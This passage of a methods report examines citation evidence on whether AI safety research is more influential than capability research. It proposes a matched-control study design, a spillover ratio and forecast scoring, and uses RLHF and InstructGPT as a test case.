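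Mosbach and colleagues then examined 456 papers that Semantic Scholar marked as highly influenced by at least one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over a third of those from outside interpretability proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias. This is good evidence against the claim that interpretability never leads to better models. But 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability weren't highly influenced by any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them.

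The figure of 28 is hard to judge without a control group. The other 22 of the 50 papers were highly influenced by interpretability research, which might be a high share for one track. Repeating the count for the machine translation or question answering track would show whether it is.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that interpretability research has grown, but that people still often see it as lacking practical impact. It argues that researchers should judge this work partly by whether it leads to concrete decisions or changes. That is difficult to measure with citations, since many citations only give background.

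*A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (Ochiai and Matsuo, 2025) directly compares interpretability with deep learning, the approach behind most recent capability gains, and reports that deep learning had 3.1 times the impact. The data include 318,061 papers from AI conferences and similar venues. The paper uses difference-in-differences, which takes the change in one group after an event and subtracts the change in another group over the same period. For deep learning, the event was its success in a 2012 image recognition contest.

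Ochiai and Matsuo define impact by the number of papers on a topic and how often those papers cite other fields, not the citations they receive. The 3.1 therefore doesn't mean that a deep learning paper receives 3.1 times as many citations. The method also assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the event, and most fields in the deep learning analysis failed a test of this assumption. The result mainly reflects how quickly deep learning grew, which matters for total influence but not for the influence of a typical paper.

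### Company and university papers

Differences between employers could also affect a comparison of safety and capability research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers used a language model, o3-mini, to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Their broad definition includes research on bias, misinformation and problems that appear after a company releases a model.

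They divided each paper's credit among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations. The figures below cover all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety.

| Institution | Papers, by share of authorship | Citations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
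| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The companies together averaged 78 citations per paper. For safety and reliability papers alone, Strauss and colleagues report total citations instead of averages, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a far higher total than any of the universities.

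Leaving out a single paper can change the averages substantially. The data omit an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, more than all of Anthropic's papers combined. Including it would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to more than 470. It is also one of the human-feedback papers whose place in a safety category is debatable.

Strauss and colleagues also ran a regression on whether a paper was among the most cited 1%, which limits the effect of outliers. After accounting for whether a paper was about safety and for its safety topic, they estimated that company papers had at most about a 9% chance of reaching the top 1%, and university papers at most 2%. But the regression doesn't account for a paper's age or its authors' earlier citations. Companies hire many well-known researchers, so some of their advantage may come from who they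 hire.

Evidence from within safety research makes this more plausible. Chu and colleagues studied 31 safety benchmarks for language models and found that those with more prominent authors tended to collect citations faster. So did benchmarks whose code ran without changes, but not those with higher coding standards.

The mix of employers could also produce a gap between safety papers and other AI papers. Companies contributed to 383 of the 1,178 safety papers, or 33%, and to 2,157 of the 8,261 papers that Strauss and colleagues list under all generative AI, or 26%. If every company paper had 78 citations and every university paper had 22, safety papers would average about 40 and generative AI papers about 37. This lead of roughly 10% would come entirely from employers. (The headline total of 9,439 papers is the sum of 8,261 and 1,178, so it may count the safety papers twice.)

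### Whether safety includes ethics

Strauss and colleagues count research on ethics and bias as part of safety, while the NLP conferences treat ethics as a separate track. An average across both may not describe either one. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined how separate safety and ethics researchers are. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

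In a network linking researchers who had written papers together, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised this to 90.7%, so the separation doesn't depend on a few prominent people.

Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics communities, which they take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors, and would exist without any division between safety and ethics.

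Safety and ethics researchers are also fairly close in the co-author network. Chains of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers were slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers. About half of the authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both the safety and ethics lists.

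Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship rather than citations and had no capability papers for comparison, so their study can't show whether safety and ethics researchers cite one another or whether either group is more influential than capability researchers. It does give some reason to report safety and ethics separately in a citation study, since the two fields have partly different authors, who may differ in standing.

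The age of the papers is another reason. *Whose Safety?* reports 318 ethics papers and 34 safety papers in 2020, but 1,213 and 1,282 in 2025. If the two were combined into one category, about 90% of its papers from 2020 would be on ethics. Papers from 2020 have had the longest to collect citations, so older ethics papers could account for much of an unadjusted citation average for "safety".

### Safety papers that depend on capable models

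Influence also runs from capability research to safety, the reverse of capability spillover, in which people use safety research to advance general capabilities. A 2026 analysis covered 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from yearly reviews of technical safety work. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 477 of them from 1 to 4 by how much their main result depended on advanced models. A score of 1 meant that the result needed no AI model, 2 that models behind the frontier were enough, 3 that more capable models strengthened a result that also held for weaker ones, and 4 that only a frontier model could have produced the result.

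| Dependence on capable models | All 477 scored works | 96 highly cited works |
|---|---|---|
| None, or older models were enough (1–2) | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Better models helped (3) | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| A frontier model was necessary (4) | 2.7% | 7.3% |

The highly cited works, those in the top quarter with at least 45.8 citations per year, depended on capable models more often than safety work in general. Only seven of them (7.3%) strictly needed a frontier model, and reclassifying three of those seven would lower the share to about 4%.

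The threshold for high citation handles outliers well, but the analysis adjusts for age less well because it only divides citations by years. If recent papers collect citations faster because more people now work on AI, the highly cited group will contain a larger share of recent papers. Its scores will then be higher, since works from before 2023 mostly scored 1 or 2.

Topic and author standing could also explain the pattern. Evaluations and benchmarks, which can attract citations because people use them, had the highest typical score. All the theoretical work scored 1 or 2, and pure theory may attract fewer citations for reasons unrelated to model access. Frontier companies contributed to 36% of the works whose authors' employers were known, but to 52% of the highly cited ones. Their work also tended to have higher scores, but it might have been highly cited because of who wrote it, even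 without better models.

The scores are uncertain too. A person rated ten works by hand and agreed with the model on five. The other five were all disagreements between a 2 and a 3, and the boundary between those levels accounts for most of the difference between highly cited works and the rest. The finding that few safety papers strictly need a frontier model is more robust, because the model placed at most 5% of the same 100 works in the top level whether its instructions favoured high or low scores.

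### The nearest study with matched controls

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) used controls to study influence within AI, but didn't compare safety with capability research. The data cover 36,113 submissions to the ICLR conference from 2017 to 2025, sorted into topics by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Huang called a paper a topic initiator if its topic's average share of submissions at least doubled between the two years before the paper and the three years after it. Relative to controls from the same year, these papers preceded 7.55-fold growth in their topics' share.

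The controls account for growth that affected the whole conference, but Huang selected the papers because their topics grew and then measured that growth, so the selection partly determines the size of the result. Every paper in the same topic and year also gets the same label, even if it contributed nothing to the growth.

Huang also compared reviewers' scores with a measure of how far a paper had redirected later research, and found almost no correlation. Accepted and rejected papers had nearly the same average on that measure. The measure isn't a citation count, but Huang notes that earlier research on ICLR also found only a weak relationship between review scores and citations. Two papers with the same review score can therefore differ greatly in how much later researchers use them.

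## Designing a matched comparison of AI safety and capability papers

Researchers could run the missing comparison at three machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The sampling frame (the full list from which a study draws its papers) would be every paper these conferences accepted from 2019 to 2025. The lists are public, and few safety papers seem to go to specialist ethics conferences instead. In the sample from *Whose Safety?*, 97.1% of safety papers appear at mainstream venues and only 63 at the three ethics venues.

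The result would apply only to papers that passed review. ICLR makes its rejected submissions public, so researchers could repeat part of the analysis with those included.

### Three labels

The study needs a definition of capability research as well as one of safety research. Treating every other paper as capability research would repeat the main problem with ETO's averages, because these conferences also accept papers on theory, medicine and other applications. Raters can instead answer two questions about each paper:

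1. Do the authors mainly aim to stop AI systems from causing harm, or to help people understand and oversee them for that purpose?
2. Do the authors present better general performance as a contribution?

The study labels a paper "safety" if the answer is yes only to the first question, "capability" if it is yes only to the second, and "both" if it is yes to both. It excludes papers for which both answers are no.

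Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, describe general capabilities as including accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. They recommend that safety researchers measure both how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it changes standard measures of general capability. When a paper reports both measurements, raters can use them to label it.

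The second question leaves out side effects because capability research has them too. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that pretraining makes models both more accurate and more robust. If side effects counted, many capability papers would be labeled "both". However, authors can get the safety label by not mentioning a gain in capability, so raters should read the results as well as the abstract. Ren and colleagues want new safety evaluations to report their correlation with capabilities, which would make this check easier.

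The main comparison uses only the papers labeled "safety" or "capability". The researchers then add the papers labeled "both" to each side in turn and report how much the result changes.

### Covariates

| Trait | How to measure it | How to match on it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the first public version appeared | Within three months |
| Authors' earlier citations | Highest total among the authors at the end of the previous year | Through the propensity score |
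| Company affiliation | Whether any author worked for a company | Exactly |
| Method type | New method, benchmark or dataset, analysis, or theory | Exactly |
| Model type | Language model, image model, game or robot agent, or other | Exactly |

Researchers can reconstruct the authors' earlier citations from OpenAlex. Each paper's record links to the works that cite it, and OpenAlex's documentation page *list works* describes how to filter works by publication year.

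Method type matters because benchmark papers and other papers attract different numbers of citations. Chu and colleagues found that papers introducing safety benchmarks for language models averaged 30.6 citations, while other papers on the same safety topics averaged 47.8. But among papers on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safety training, the benchmark papers gained citations faster. Because the difference varies by topic, exact matching on method type works better than a single adjustment for all benchmark papers, at least if the controls come from similar areas.

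Method and model type are settled before publication, so a paper's citations can't affect them, but a team may choose them together with its subject. For example, a team that moves into safety might switch from image models to language models, and the switch alone could bring more citations. A funder deciding whether to support the move would want to count those extra citations, whereas someone studying only the subject's effect would not. The study should therefore report the matched difference both with and without method and model type among the matched traits.

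### Safety topics with no counterpart

Some safety papers will have no usable control because capability researchers don't write that kind of paper. Interpretability is the largest example, making up over a quarter of the safety papers in the conference-paper tracker. Many interpretability papers analyse a model without trying to improve it. The answer to the second question is no for these papers, so the capability group will contain few like them.

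Suppose 60 analysis papers on language models came out in the same three months, 57 on safety and three on capabilities. The propensity score for that kind of paper is 0.95, and each capability paper would have to serve as the control for 19 safety papers. If one of those three were famous, its citations would determine the result for the whole group.

AI control has a similar but smaller problem, as does agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how ideal agents reason. Papers on alignment training are much easier to match because many capability papers also propose ways to fine-tune a language model.

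Researchers could stop matching on method type for the topics that lack controls. The control for an interpretability paper might then be a paper by a similar team that introduces a new training method. This comparison is still informative about what the team could have done instead, but it mixes the effect of the subject with the effect of the type of paper. If researchers drop these topics instead, they should list them beside the main result, which would no longer describe safety research as a whole.

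### Outcomes and sample size

The citation window is three years from a paper's first public version. A two-year window would disadvantage papers that gather citations slowly, and a five-year window would exclude every paper published after 2021.

The main outcome is the ratio of the two groups' geometric means. The researchers should also name the other outcomes in advance: the share of papers in the top 10% for their year, total citations, and citations from capability papers. They would run the usual sensitivity and leave-one-out tests.

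With one control for each safety paper, the number of papers needed in each group is about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of log citations and δ is the logarithm of the ratio the study should be able to detect. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If σ is 1.3 and the ratio is 1.2, δ is 0.182 and *n* is about 800. The answer depends heavily on σ. Over the range of variances that Thelwall cites for real subjects, from 1.0 to 2.8, *n* runs from about 470 to 1,320.

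With this much spread, a 20% citation advantage for safety papers would mean that the safety paper has more citations than its control in only about 54% of pairs.

The tracker labels only about 215 papers from 2019 to 2023 as safety research, so a study at the end of 2026 would be too small. The table gives the smallest lead in geometric means that a study could reliably detect as more windows close, assuming every safety paper has a match.

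| Safety papers with a full three-year window | Windows closed by | With one control each | With three controls each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 215 (2019–2023) | End of 2026 | 42% | 33% |
| 585 (2019–2024) | End of 2027 | 24% | 19% |
| 1,329 (2019–2025) | End of 2028 | 15% | 12% |

By the end of 2027, the study could just about detect a 20% lead with three controls per paper. Detecting it would probably take another year, because some papers won't find a match and some labels will be wrong. If random labelling errors shrink the gap in log citations to three quarters of its true size, the study needs about 1.8 times as many papers (1/0.75²).

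Small topics have too few papers to test separately. With one control each, the tracker's 55 papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities would need about twice their controls' citations for the study to reliably detect a difference. The nine papers on AI control would need more than five times as many. The actual thresholds would be higher, because these counts include recent papers whose citation windows are still open. Researchers could combine small topics into larger groups, but they should choose the groups before seeing the citations.

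### Measuring capability spillover

To measure capability spillover, researchers need to know which papers cite the safety papers, and the matched difference doesn't show that. If they count only citations from later papers at the same three conferences, they can label the citing papers by the same rule and take the citations from those papers' reference lists.

Suppose they find these citations.

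| | From 2,000 later safety papers | From 20,000 later capability papers |
|---|---|---|
| To 500 safety papers | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| To 10,000 capability papers | 12,000 | 200,000 |

About 45% of the citations to safety papers come from capability papers, but this share overstates the spillover because capability papers make up 91% of the citing papers. Later safety papers cite an average of three of the 500 safety papers, while later capability papers cite an average of 0.25.

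Capability papers could outnumber safety papers on the cited side as well, as they do here by 20 to one. To correct for this, researchers can divide each count in the right-hand column by the number of papers cited:

spillover ratio = (5,000 / 500) / (200,000 / 10,000) = 10 / 20 = 0.5.

So later capability research cites a safety paper half as often as it cites a capability paper. Both citation rates in the ratio come from the same citing papers, so the number of those papers and the length of their reference lists cancel out. In the matched version, the researchers replace the 10,000 capability papers with the controls so that differences in age and authors' standing don't distort the ratio.

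Total citations would not have shown this. In the example, safety papers average 22 citations and capability papers 21.2, so the two groups look almost equally influential, although they influence different readers.

A citation from a capability paper isn't always spillover, because the paper may have used a safety benchmark to check a new model for harmful answers or mentioned a safety paper only to disagree with it. Disagreement can also be more common in one direction. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that 5.5% of the AI ethics papers that referred to AI safety confronted it directly, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers that referred to ethics. Raters should therefore read a sample of the 5,000 citations to estimate how many come from papers that used safety research to improve a model's general performance.

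The ratio may also depend on very few papers, so it needs a leave-one-out test too.

### Human feedback as a test case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example of safety research that may have advanced capabilities. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second one scores highly.

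In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People gave feedback on only about 0.1% of the agents' interactions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to the language model GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

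The InstructGPT paper is hard to label as either safety or capability research. It presents its method as a way to align models with what users want, and reports more truthful and less toxic answers. But people also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On standard language tests, InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3, if anything. So a rater who looks only at benchmark scores could call it a safety paper, while one who looks at usefulness would call it both.

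Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that training a model on people's preferences over general tasks can make it more capable, because users prefer smarter models. The most accurate label for papers on this kind of training seems to be "both safety and capability".

The paper's citation count is also uncertain. One website listed 4,260 citations for Ouyang and colleagues in April 2026, apparently from OpenAlex, while another listed 19,484 in May without naming its database. The paper can't have gained that many citations in the seven weeks between the two counts. Strauss and colleagues put the figure at about 13,000 in 2025, around the time the three-year window closed.

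Suppose a study has 200 safety papers and 200 controls, and each group has a mean of 60 citations and a geometric mean of 30. The next table adds the InstructGPT paper, which has 13,000 citations.

| Label | Mean of safety papers | Mean of controls | Ratio of geometric means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, so left out | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Safety | 124 | 60 | 1.03 |
| Capability, and chosen as a control | 60 | 125 | 0.97 |
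| Capability, but not chosen as a control | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |

With arithmetic means, labeling InstructGPT as a safety or a capability paper determines whether safety papers have twice as many citations as their controls or half as many. With geometric means, the label moves the result by about 3% either way. InstructGPT is always included in the comparison if it is labeled a safety paper, but as a capability paper it is included only if it matches a safety paper.

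The label also affects the spillover ratio. Suppose 2,500 of InstructGPT's citations come from capability papers at the three conferences and 500 come from safety papers there. If it counts as a safety paper, capability papers cite each safety paper an average of 15 times instead of 10, and the ratio rises from 0.5 to about 0.75, whereas the ratio stays at about 0.5 if it counts as a capability paper. Raters need to apply the same rule to the papers that cite it. If they label InstructGPT as safety research but label later papers that improve on its method as capability research, the inconsistent labels create spillover.

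The 2017 paper would matter less to the main comparison, even if the study went back that far. Its three-year window closed in 2020, before InstructGPT existed, so the window excludes any citations from the paper's later use in language models. If the paper had 1,000 citations by then, classifying it as a safety paper would raise the safety mean in the example from 60 to about 65. Its long-run influence is much greater. In March 2026 the website Paper Digest ranked Christiano and colleagues' paper 15th in influence among NeurIPS 2017 papers and Ouyang and colleagues' paper first among those from 2022.

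### Did this research speed up AI?

Paul Christiano, an author of both papers, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align AI systems is to have people evaluate what the systems do and to train the systems on those evaluations. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. He wanted to get a basic version working so that researchers could study how it fails and then try more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

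Christiano thought the harm was small. He believed others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important, and that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well. His wild guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also argued that avoiding such work to slow progress would make later progress faster and more abrupt.

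A critic replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI and attributed at least half of it to RLHF. The critic also said that the only other laboratory to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

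Their estimates are closer than their argument suggests. The "few days" refers to Christiano's own work, while the critic was estimating the effect of ChatGPT. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT sped up AI by one to four weeks, and the critic estimated eight to 16. Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion once the critic explained that it was 2% to 5% of a broadly defined total. Much of the remaining gap comes from the critic's guess that this money would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as other AI investment. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, the critic's estimate for RLHF is at least four to eight weeks.

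Citations could help with two parts of this dispute. One is whether other people were about to develop RLHF anyway. The critic wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations without close ties to Christiano. Researchers could search for papers from before ChatGPT's release that trained language models on human feedback, then check whether the authors had worked with the OpenAI team. They would need to trace people as well as employers, since Geoffrey Irving, for example, led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models before he moved to DeepMind. Finding several independent papers would support Christiano. Finding none would support the critic, but less strongly, because companies may not have published their work.

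The other question is whether RLHF helped later safety research, as Christiano claims. If it did, many safety papers should build on it, and they should do so more often than they build on comparable papers from the same period. Raters would have to exclude papers that use RLHF only because the models they study were already trained with it.

Citations can't show what would have happened without the research. Many of the citations to the InstructGPT paper came after ChatGPT became famous, and people may have cited the paper because of the product. Citations also can't show how much investment ChatGPT caused, how many weeks that investment sped up AI development, or how much harm the speedup did.

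Dividing citations among papers doesn't solve the problem either. One commenter pointed out that if two founders are both essential to a company, each can claim its whole impact, so their claims add up to twice the total. The same could be true of RLHF and the chat interface.

Comparing models directly would give better evidence about whether RLHF made them more useful. OpenAI had two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained by supervised learning on highly rated answers and one by reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Other commenters noted that the second version might also have had different training data, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

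Christiano seems to be right that someone would have developed RLHF eventually, but the dispute is about how much earlier it came, and his argument doesn't show that the difference was only days. The critic's $10 billion is a guess about a product, which is weak evidence about the effect of a paper. Christiano says that improving RLHF isn't automatically alignment research, so raters should judge each RLHF paper on its own aims and results instead of giving the whole topic one label.

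### Research that citations miss

The history of RLHF also includes a lot of influence that a citation database would miss. Christiano wrote his first post on the idea in 2015, two years before the paper. In 2017 he and a colleague built a prototype with language models, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Other members of the team later worked on putting the method into OpenAI's products, and a product can affect the whole industry without adding any citations to the paper behind its method.

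Leaving out unpublished company research could bias the comparison in either direction. If companies publish their safety research but keep their best capability research secret, the capability group will lack some of its most influential work, and the comparison will overstate the relative influence of safety papers. Secret capability projects may also use published safety research, but the table would omit their citations to both safety and capability papers. The spillover ratio would therefore be too low only if secret projects use safety research more, relative to capability research, than published projects do.

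Blog posts are easier to study because some forums record which posts link to one another. The page with Christiano's defence lists 22 posts and comments that link to it, including five duplicates on another forum, leaving 17. These links are a kind of forward citation, but researchers shouldn't add them to citations in papers, because people link to posts much more casually and for different reasons. Researchers could instead match safety posts with other posts on the same forum from the same month.

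System cards are reports that AI companies publish with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safety tests. They are some of the best public evidence that a company used a piece of safety research, but citation databases may not index their references. Researchers could read every system card from a given period, record which techniques and tests each company used, and count how many companies had adopted something from each safety paper and its control. The count would miss anything the companies chose not to disclose, and they have more reason to disclose safety methods than training methods.

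### Testing the estimate as a forecast

Researchers who analyse past papers can choose labels and covariates that give the answer they expect, perhaps without noticing. To prevent this, they could label and match safety and capability papers as they come out in 2027, before anyone has cited them, and publish the labels, the pairs and a forecast straight away. The last citation windows would close at the end of 2030.

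Suppose a study of the 215 earlier safety papers, with three controls each, finds that safety papers have a geometric mean 15% higher than their controls. The standard error of the log ratio is then about 0.10. Suppose the new sample has 1,000 safety papers, which gives a standard error of about 0.05, and the researchers allow another 0.10 for real change between the two periods. The combined uncertainty is

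√(0.10² + 0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.15.

The forecast for the new ratio is then 1.15, with an 80% interval from about 0.95 to 1.40. There is about an 82% chance that the ratio will be above 1, in favor of safety papers.

A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 82% scores 0.03 if safety papers come out ahead and 0.67 if they don't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

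One outcome can't show whether the method works, because a bad forecast will often be right by luck. The researchers should also forecast the spillover ratio, the share of papers in the top 10%, and the results for each large topic and each later year. They should compare their forecasts' scores with those of two simple rules, one predicting that the groups will be equal and the other that the last ratio will repeat. If forecasts based on the matched estimates don't score better than these rules, a forecaster has little reason to use the estimates.

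The labels have to stay fixed even if a paper later becomes famous for something else. Raters today would find it hard to judge the InstructGPT paper, which appeared in March 2022, without considering ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. A language model that labels papers has the same problem, so its training data should end before the papers appear.
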